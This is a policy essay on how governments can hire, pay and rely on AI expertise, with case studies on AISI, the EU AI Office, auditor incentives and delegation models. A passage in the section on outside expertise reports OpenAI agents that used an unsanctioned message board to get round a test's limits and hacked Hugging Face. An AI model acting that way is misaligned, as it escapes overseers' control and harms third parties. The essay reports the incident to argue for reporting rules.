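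Experiments on how people interpret evidence are less reassuring. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues surveyed 954 Danish local politicians, showing them user satisfaction figures for two service providers, such as two schools, and asking which did better. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others saw one provider labelled public and the other private. When they saw the public and private labels, politicians misread the figures more often if the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatisation. This is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to support what they already believe. More evidence made the politicians rely more on their prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the effect.

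Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw results from an evaluation, and estimated again. They revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and took too little account of how uncertain the results were.

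*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate of progress. At 1.3 times, developers make a year's progress at the old rate in about nine months, while at 3 times they make it in four. A minister who ignores this uncertainty and remembers only the central figure, "twice", will plan for six months and may be badly wrong in either direction. An adviser could prevent this by leaving out the central figure at first and asking what the minister would do at each end of the range.

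The Danish result suggests briefing politicians before AI safety becomes a party issue, because once they have taken sides, more evidence may harden their positions. This is a guess based on a survey about schools and other local services, and politicians may respond differently to evidence about AI.

None of the four experiments tested the problem Burnham faced. Brazilian mayors learned about a cheap policy that researchers had already tried, and could copy it with little political risk. AISI's letter was about systems that do not exist yet, and acting on it could mean confronting some of the world's most valuable companies. The experiments also measured whether politicians changed their beliefs or actions, or read a table correctly, not whether they could tell a good expert from a bad one. In Zelizer's study, a persuasive but mistaken briefing might have won just as many cosponsors.

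### Advisers who work for the legislature

A legislature can employ its own specialists to judge what governments and companies tell it. The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Twelve members of Congress governed it, split equally between the chambers and the parties. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups, and set out policy options without recommending one. This left the political choice to Congress and made it harder for either party to dismiss the analysis as partisan.

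One OTA study dealt with a problem similar to the present one with AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to build a defence against nuclear missiles that would depend on very complicated software, which nobody could test in a real nuclear war. OTA concluded in 1988 that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used. Members of Congress could not have worked this out on their own, and the Defense Department was not a neutral adviser, because it was running the programme.

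OTA's critics complained that its studies took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the work. A new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending closed the office. Supporters have tried several times to bring it back. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out. The same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review Congress requested, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead.

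Some of OTA's work has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. GAO created a science and technology team in 2019. In April 2025 it published an assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI, and found that developers generally did not report details of their energy and water use. In September 2025 it published a short explainer on AI agents. GAO has a strong reputation for independence, and its auditors are used to asking organisations for records. But in studying energy use it faced the same obstacle as Byrne, because an assessor can only analyse what companies disclose.

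Britain's equivalent is POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which began in 1989 and became permanent in 2001. It writes briefings, typically four pages long, on subjects that have recently included AI agents. Outside experts review the briefings before publication, and POST, like OTA, makes no recommendations. An MP can learn from a briefing where specialists agree and what a technical term means. But POST has a small staff and no laboratory, so it cannot check whether AISI has tested a model properly.

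Committee staff choose witnesses, draft questions and notice when an answer is incomplete. They usually cover many subjects, so legislatures also bring in specialists for limited periods. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress for a year at a time since 1973, and the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students for about three months. A fellow who has run AI evaluations could tell an MP what to ask about a developer's tests. But fellows take their knowledge with them when they leave, so the next inquiry may have to start again.

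None of these arrangements would have got Byrne the unredacted METR report. A small permanent staff working for the MPs, with security clearance and a duty of confidentiality, might have been able to read it at Anthropic's offices and tell the committee only whether the redacted passages supported METR's conclusions. The MPs would still have had to trust their staff's judgment.

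## Recruiting and keeping specialists in government

Governments often struggle to fill the posts they approve for AI specialists. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to a Government Accountability Office finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

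### Obstacles to hiring

Civil services mostly set pay by grade, with a salary range for each grade. This stops managers from overpaying their favourites but takes little account of what a skill is worth elsewhere. In the United States, the ordinary federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could raise that to $250,600. The median software engineer at AI companies earns over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood from a think tank allied with President Trump. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies.

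Slow hiring tends to lose the best applicants first. People with frontier AI skills are used to starting a job within about a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Recruitment to the British civil service, which the Commission regulates, usually takes far longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100 applicants are outstanding, and each of them has a 15% chance per week of taking another job, compared with 5% for the other 80. After one week, 17 outstanding applicants and 76 others are still available. After 16 weeks, about 37 applicants remain and only one or two of them are outstanding, so the outstanding share has fallen from 20% to 4%. The share will fall whenever better candidates get other offers sooner.

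AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but security vetting depends partly on where they have lived. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. A researcher who arrives from California can therefore start testing models at once, but may have to wait years before she can explain her results in a classified meeting. Wallich, the former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that this prevents some experts from sharing their technical knowledge where officials need it.

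Short contracts make it easier to try government work, but they require constant hiring. An employer that hires everyone for two years has to replace half its staff every year to stay the same size. If each recruit spends six months getting a clearance and learning the job, the employer gets only 18 months of fully productive work from each.

Specialists who stay can run out of promotions. In a grade system, a large pay rise usually requires a higher grade, and higher grades mostly involve managing people and budgets, so an excellent evaluator may have to stop evaluating to earn more. Wallich also mentioned rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration in Britain.

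### Staff, money and pay at the three bodies

AISI is the largest of the three specialist bodies. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, when the Commission answered a parliamentary question shortly before August 2026. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

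ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. IFP, an American think tank, put the figure at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it included part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimated that one technical specialist costs around $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 specialists, with nothing left for computing.

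| | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 250 (August 2025) | money for about 28 specialists (estimate, 2026) | over 140 (before August 2026) |
| Technical staff | about 90 (August 2025) | no comparable figure | most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (before August 2026) |
| Budget | about $80 million a year (November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | €46.5 million (2025) |
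| Advertised pay or pay limit | £65,000 to £145,000 (September 2026) | $195,200 on the ordinary scale (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax (2025) |

A shortage of money for posts explains the American centre's small size better than the pay limit does. AISI's maximum pay of £145,000 is about $196,000 at the exchange rate that Transformer used in 2025, almost exactly the top of the ordinary American scale. The US centre can also go above that scale for senior researchers under special hiring powers. The Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, but IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP checked its estimate against staffing at AISI and similar bodies, so the estimate rests partly on the assumption that AISI is about the right size.

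Britain is meanwhile adding to its lead. On 24 October, HM Treasury promised AISI a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### How AISI pays more than normal grades

The AI Security Institute (AISI) splits a specialist's salary into a base, set at normal civil service levels, and a "technical allowance". *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advert with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level. Both are paid as ordinary salary, so the specialist earns nearly twice the base.

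The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £21,600 a year. The same percentage of the full £145,000 would be about £42,000. This £20,400 difference matters when comparing the job with an ordinary civil service post.

The allowance also helps AISI get around the promotion problem. AISI's top two levels have the same base salary, so a researcher who moves up from £135,000 to £145,000 gets the whole £10,000 rise through the allowance.

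However, the totals have not kept up with inflation. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's advert *Research Scientist* listed the same £145,000 maximum, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the only gain for a new recruit at that level is about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. The institute's pay seems generous by civil service standards, but its real value is falling while AI companies compete for the same people.

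### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, in which anyone eligible can apply. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify it. When AISI approached the Commission in 2024, it needed to quickly hire people with skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

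The two bodies piloted "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection, without making a separate case for each candidate. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission gained confidence as AISI reported on its hiring, and raised the number of exceptions that AISI's parent department could use. It has since extended the method to other organisations. AISI still uses open competition for some posts, including the research job it advertised in 2025.

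The fairness objection is that open competition protects the public from patronage. A manager who can skip it may hire friends, or recruit only from the few companies and universities she already knows, while equally good people never hear about the job. Recruits from a small circle may also have the same blind spots, a problem for a body that judges AI companies. Civil servants elsewhere may reasonably object that a colleague with the same base salary gets almost twice their pay.

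Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, replied that it had helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. The interviews and regular reporting support her claim, since AISI had to show it was choosing people for their ability. The Commission publishes exceptions only for directors in the senior civil service (Pay Band 2) and above, and most AISI researchers are probably below that level, so publication is a weaker safeguard. The Commission could answer more of the objection by publishing how many researchers AISI hires this way and where they worked before.

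The Commission set the allowance for the science department, but a minister has told Parliament that AISI will move from that department to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The arrangement may soon need revisiting as a result.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office has much less freedom in hiring than AISI. All Commission staff must be EU citizens, so the office has to turn away Canadian or Indian researchers whom AISI could recruit. Transformer also found informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that many of them went to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

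The Office's 2026 recruitment round shows how the other obstacles combine. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to register their interest by 8 September for about 40 contract jobs in 2027, subject to the EU's budget. Applicants need two official EU languages and must pass a selection test. Recruits start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years at most. An engineer with an offer from a company in Paris would have to turn it down to take a test and an interview for a chance at an initial one-year contract in Brussels.

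The 40 jobs are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first three are in the Commission's highest grade group for contract staff, and the paralegals are in the one below. An AI researcher and a lawyer are therefore in the same group, although an AI company might offer the researcher several times what that group pays. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but are not competitive for people with AI expertise.

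Despite these rules, the Office hired 27 technology specialists through two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit has attracted people from Google, Oxford and AISI. But at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. That autumn, the Office was still looking for a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, more than nine months after applications for the adviser's job had closed.

### Whether higher pay attracts the right people

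Raising pay could backfire if it attracts people who care mainly about money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), in a Mexican government programme hiring community development agents for poor municipalities. They randomly assigned recruitment sites to offer either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month for the same job. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

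The higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and at least as interested in public service as those who applied at the lower wage. It also made people more likely to accept an offer, and a 10% pay rise would increase the supply of recruits by an estimated 20%. Candidates were less willing to take jobs far from home or in worse-off municipalities, but higher pay made them more willing to work in the latter. This last result may be relevant to the AI Office, whose recruits have to move to a city that many of them would not choose.

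Other evidence is less favourable to higher pay. For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied what people in Uganda heard about the likely earnings in a new job promoting health in villages. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged some of the most socially motivated, who took the money as a sign that the job did less for the community. Socially motivated recruits also tended to stay longer and perform better. The results may differ from Mexico's because the job in Uganda was new, so applicants had to guess what it was like from the pay.

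Testing AI safety in government is also a fairly new kind of job. But a researcher who accepts £145,000 when a company would pay her several times as much is still making an obvious sacrifice, so a moderate rise seems unlikely to attract people who only want money. It is harder to say how much a rise would help. The Mexican experiment raised pay by a third, while matching AI companies would mean multiplying it. The researchers also studied only who took the jobs, not how well they later did them.

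### Fellowships, reserves and permanent teams

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the largest current attempt to bring in technical staff for short periods. It places early-career technologists in federal agencies for about two years. According to Salvador and colleagues, more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. By May 2026 OPM had hired roughly 200, of whom only 10 had started work. On 17 November, OPM director Scott Kupor said that about 500 engineers were working in agencies, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). He thought the programme was "going really well", and OPM still expects to reach its goal.

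Based on these figures, the main problem seems to be the delay between when people are chosen and when they start work. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official said that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. US agencies can already skip many of the usual selection steps for technical AI jobs until 2028, but that doesn't shorten the wait after someone is hired.

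Fellowships are a good way to find people who might like government work, but a junior engineer on a two-year posting is a poor substitute for an experienced evaluator. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent federal jobs. The two years would then be more like a trial period, and agencies could keep the fellows who did well.

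A reserve would let the government call on outside specialists in a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps whose members would already have security clearance. It also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which the government would sign in advance and activate only when it needed someone. Salvador and colleagues propose a part-time version of the Tech Force that would let members keep their company jobs while working for the government up to 130 days a year.

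Reserves make most sense for rare skills, because a small centre cannot keep a specialist in every category busy all year. It might need someone who can trace tampered training data only once or twice a year. Reservists must be vetted in advance, since vetting can take months and a crisis may last only days. But a serious AI incident would also be a crisis for the companies that employ most reservists, and they may refuse to release their best people. The government could test this with an unannounced exercise, counting how many reservists turn up and how soon they can start work.

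Reservists would also need someone to brief them and check their work. A permanent team knows which tests the government has already run, how each developer's models usually behave and whom to call at each company. It can keep routine evaluations going between crises, and its members have time to get higher security clearances. A government should therefore probably build its permanent team first and then add a reserve.

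In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the American centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if it passes, the bill would only permit Congress to fund the centre, which could not hire anyone until Congress approved the money in a separate spending law.

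## Relying on expertise from outside government

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can get help from AI developers, auditors, universities and charities, or use AI tools to do some of the work. This is often quicker and cheaper than hiring, but officials may become unable to tell whether the answers they receive are right.

### Who supplies the expertise

AI developers can tell officials things about their models that no outsider could work out, but officials also depend on them to report their own failures. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to get round the limits of a test, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in the House of Commons, asked ministers what reporting requirements covered such incidents. Without a requirement, officials may learn of a failure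 only if the developer announces it or a victim notices.

Contractors bring skills that a department needs only occasionally, but they also learn the most from the work and take that knowledge with them when the contract ends. After five years of contracting out its testing, a department may have nobody left who can judge the next contractor's bid. If an AI company pays for an audit, the government gets a free inspection, but the auditor is working for the company it inspects.

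Academics and charities usually have more freedom to publish bad news. They still need access to models, mostly on the developers' terms, and some have closer ties to a company. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) describes how Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped it get access to Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after the dean announced that Stubbs was leaving that role, Anthropic announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board. He stayed on the faculty's AI committee. The trust oversees Anthropic, so the move may be proper, but a minister who wants independent advice from a professor should ask about such ties.

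AI tools may reduce the number of specialists a government needs. An official can have a model read thousands of pages of test logs, list where the logs differ from the developer's summary, and write code to rerun a test. If researchers at OpenAI can each direct agents that do several days' work in one day, a small government testing team might be able to do the same. These tools help skilled evaluators much more than they replace them, because someone has to notice when an agent has rerun the wrong test.

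The best models also come from the companies that officials oversee. If Anthropic's staff used Claude to check a safety report and missed an error, a regulator who checks the report with Claude may miss it for the same reason. Models can also be biased toward their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own writing above other texts that people considered equally good. Officials can reduce these problems by using models from competing developers and by planting errors in a report to see whether the models find them.

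People who rely on a tool may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. If evaluators lose skill in the same way, a government that uses AI for routine testing should still have its staff do some of that testing by hand.

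### How regulators come to favour an industry

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic account, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few companies may each gain so much from a rule that keeps out competitors that they are willing to offer politicians money and votes for it. Hardly any of the millions of customers who lose by the rule find it worth fighting, because each loses only a little. In AI, large developers might lobby for a licence that smaller rivals could not afford.

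A regulator can also favour an industry without anyone buying its support. If officials get nearly all their evidence from developers, they may reason honestly from a one-sided selection of facts and reach the developers' conclusions. Replacing them with more honest officials would not help, because the new officials would see the same evidence.

The law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An AI official whose friends work at the leading developers may find an argument more convincing when it comes from them, while sincerely believing that she serves the public. A ban on gifts would do little to prevent this, but recruits and advisers from more varied backgrounds might help. A shared outlook does not always make officials lenient. Many researchers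 at AI companies worry about catastrophic accidents, so officials close to them may take those risks more seriously than, say, discrimination by hiring software.

Outsiders have a hard time telling why a regulator agrees with a company, and sometimes the company is right. One clue is how the regulator responds to independent evidence. Officials who only lacked information should change their position when they get it, while those who share the industry's outlook or need its support are more likely to explain the evidence away.

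### Moves between government and industry

Governments need some people who have worked at AI companies, because these people know how developers run their tests and which results look suspicious. Many of them would not take a government job if it stopped them from returning to the industry. But officials who hope to work for a company later may oversee it less strictly.

Evidence from other fields suggests that whether officials favor firms that might hire them depends on what those firms are looking for. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and found that those who left for private law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules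 more aggressively. A law firm that defends companies against the regulator wants someone who has shown she can win cases. An AI evaluator can similarly impress a developer by finding faults that the developer's own staff missed, but an official who decides whether to fine the developer has a stronger reason to be lenient.

There is less evidence about AI officials. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former US chief AI officers, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is some evidence against the idea that officials use such posts to enter the AI industry. But chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of AI, so the result may not apply to people who oversee developers. Career histories also cannot show whether the hope of a job affected an official's decisions. Campaigners collect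 individual cases, as in Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), but a list of people with industry ties does not show how many officials have none.

British officials had tried to manage Matt Clifford's conflict of interest before Onwurah objected in September 2026 to his chairing ARIA while working for Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to her that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to profit from anything he learned at ARIA. His appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September, and he decided to resign four days later. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want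 the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

Clifford remained chair until 6 November under stricter rules. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage through recusal from certain decisions. McDonald did not name one, but he asked his officials to look at ways of strengthening the process. After the resignation, Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

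Clifford's departure from ARIA ended one conflict of interest, but he kept the knowledge he already had. Darling (2026) objected in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. A compulsory gap between government and industry jobs would make such contacts less valuable. It could also put off the specialists governments most need. If the gap were a year, a researcher on a two-year government contract would have to accept a ban half as long as the job. A narrower rule could let her return to research at a developer immediately but bar her from lobbying her former colleagues for some years.

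### An experiment with pollution auditors

In many industries, companies choose and pay the auditors who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative there in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

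The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

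The researchers also had engineers take measurements under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, so many auditors had probably invented their figures.

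Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives more than from better auditors. Plants under the new system reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

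Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The regulator could also fine the plants or shut them down, so they had reason to fear an honest report. An honest audit might achieve much less where nobody has the power to act on it.

### Who picks and pays AI auditors

American AI policy now relies on auditors whom the developers choose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets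 deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls, which the auditors would check against, are not due until 31 January, a month after the hiring deadline.

Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI audits, says in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Both would probably gain from rules that favour established audit firms, but Gujarat's old system supports their concern.

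Illinois has gone further than the Accord. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the audits start in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on site. The state then receives a redacted copy of the report.

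These terms prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. That incentive could be stronger than in Gujarat, because few companies are large enough to need such an audit, and an auditor who lost one as a client would lose a large part of the market. The developer also writes much of the standards it is audited against. SB 315 requires each company to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company could pass its audit by following a weak framework.

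The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help fund them through industry fees. This would adopt two of the Gujarat changes, since developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. However, the fees would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify under the Illinois law at first, because financial auditors tend to lack AI expertise and AI researchers tend to lack audit experience. Random assignment would still help with only four or five auditors, as long as none had other business with the developer.

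Repeating an AI auditor's work is harder than repeating a chimney measurement. Gujarat's engineers could put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number, but someone repeating an AI test has to reproduce the auditor's whole set-up to get a comparable result. Auditors would have to keep detailed records to allow this, and a developer's ban on note-taking could make that difficult.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

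For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Flying became extremely safe during that time, so the practice must have some merit. It also saves the government a lot of money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

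He was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds without making sure the FAA's engineers understood the change. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

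The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. That year Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need.

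More FAA staff might not have prevented the crashes. The agency meant to review the riskiest items itself, but it relied partly on Boeing's descriptions to identify them, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system. Officials who delegate checks to a company therefore still need enough independent knowledge to choose what to check themselves. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in 2020, but it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

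AI oversight would start from a weaker position. The Boeing employees had formal duties to the FAA and followed detailed standards that engineers had developed over decades. An AI developer's testers usually have no duty to a regulator, and few of the standards they might follow are settled.

### What government must be able to do itself

A government can contract out most testing, but it needs its own staff to decide what to test, choose who does it and check a sample of the results. Suppose an auditor reports on 100 tests and misreports 20 of them. If officials rerun ten of the tests at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. A small team can therefore catch an auditor who cheats on a large scale, and the risk of being caught should discourage others from cheating.

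Random checks are much less likely to catch an auditor who misreports only a few results. If only two of the 100 tests were misreported, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 19%, and one of the two might be the test for help with biological weapons. Officials should therefore always rerun the most important tests and choose the rest at random. They need contributory expertise in at least the most important tests, because officials with only interactional expertise cannot tell when a plausible result is false.

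Besides funding, the team needs access to the models and the original test records. SB 315 gives Illinois only a redacted report, which doesn't contain enough to rerun the tests. The think tank IFP estimated a cost of $350,000 a year for a federal specialist. At that rate, a state team of six would cost $2.1 million a year. Illinois will already charge large developers fees to cover administering the law, and it could pay for the team in the same way.

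## Who decides once the specialists have reported

After specialists report on an AI model, elected officials can treat the report as advice and decide for themselves what to do about the model. Or they can delegate the decision to an agency that probably knows more than they do but may have different goals.

### A model of delegation

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran analysed this choice in *Delegating Powers* (1999). In a simple version of their model, a legislature decides how strict AI safeguards should be. It has a goal, but the outcome also depends on facts it doesn't know, such as how easily people can get round the safeguards. Its loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its goal, so one miss is worse than two misses half the size.

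If the legislature writes the rule itself, facts it doesn't know push the outcome away from its goal by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², so the legislature's expected loss is σ².

An agency studies the facts before it acts, which leaves a smaller error e, with an average of zero and a variance of s². But the agency aims for its own goal, which differs from the legislature's by b. The outcome therefore misses the legislature's goal by b + e, and the expected loss is:

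E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2bE[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term disappears because the agency's errors average zero. The legislature should delegate if b² + s² is below σ².

Suppose σ² = 4 and b = 1. The legislature's loss is 4 if it decides alone. If it delegates to an agency that understands the technology well, with s² = 1, its loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2. If the agency knows only slightly more than the legislature, with s² = 3.5, delegating raises the loss to 4.5. Delegating is better only when s² is below 3. When b is above 2, the difference in goals is large enough that delegating produces a loss above 4 even if the agency makes no errors.

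Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 major American laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as the b² term would suggest. Legislators cannot observe b or s² directly, but some of Goldman's evidence helps them estimate both. An agency's interests give clues about b, and its track record gives clues about s².

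### Weak agencies and the incentive to learn

The basic model assumes that an agency can carry out whatever it decides. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, dropped this assumption and found that officials in weak agencies have less reason to obey the law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law allows safeguards of any strictness from 2 to 6, and an official would prefer 7. In a competent agency, she can aim for 6 and achieve it. In a weak one, the result may be up to two points above or below her target, so she must aim for 4 to be sure of obeying the law. That is so far from 7 that she may prefer to aim for 7 and risk the penalty.

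Politicians then struggle to control the agency with stricter laws. Huber and McCarty also concluded that politicians in such countries have little incentive to reform the agencies or the courts, so the weakness lasts.

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why officials would become experts. In their model, expertise takes effort to acquire and is useful only in the official's government job. Officials who care about policy ("zealots") will make the effort if they expect to use what they learn, but officials indifferent to policy ("slackers") will not, because they don't value discretion.

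To measure this incentive with the earlier numbers, suppose the official's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from her goal. If the legislature keeps the decision, her expected loss is σ² + b² = 5, however much she has studied. If she studies until s² = 1 and the legislature then delegates, her expected loss is 1. She would therefore put up to 4 units of effort into studying if she expected it to win her discretion, and none otherwise.

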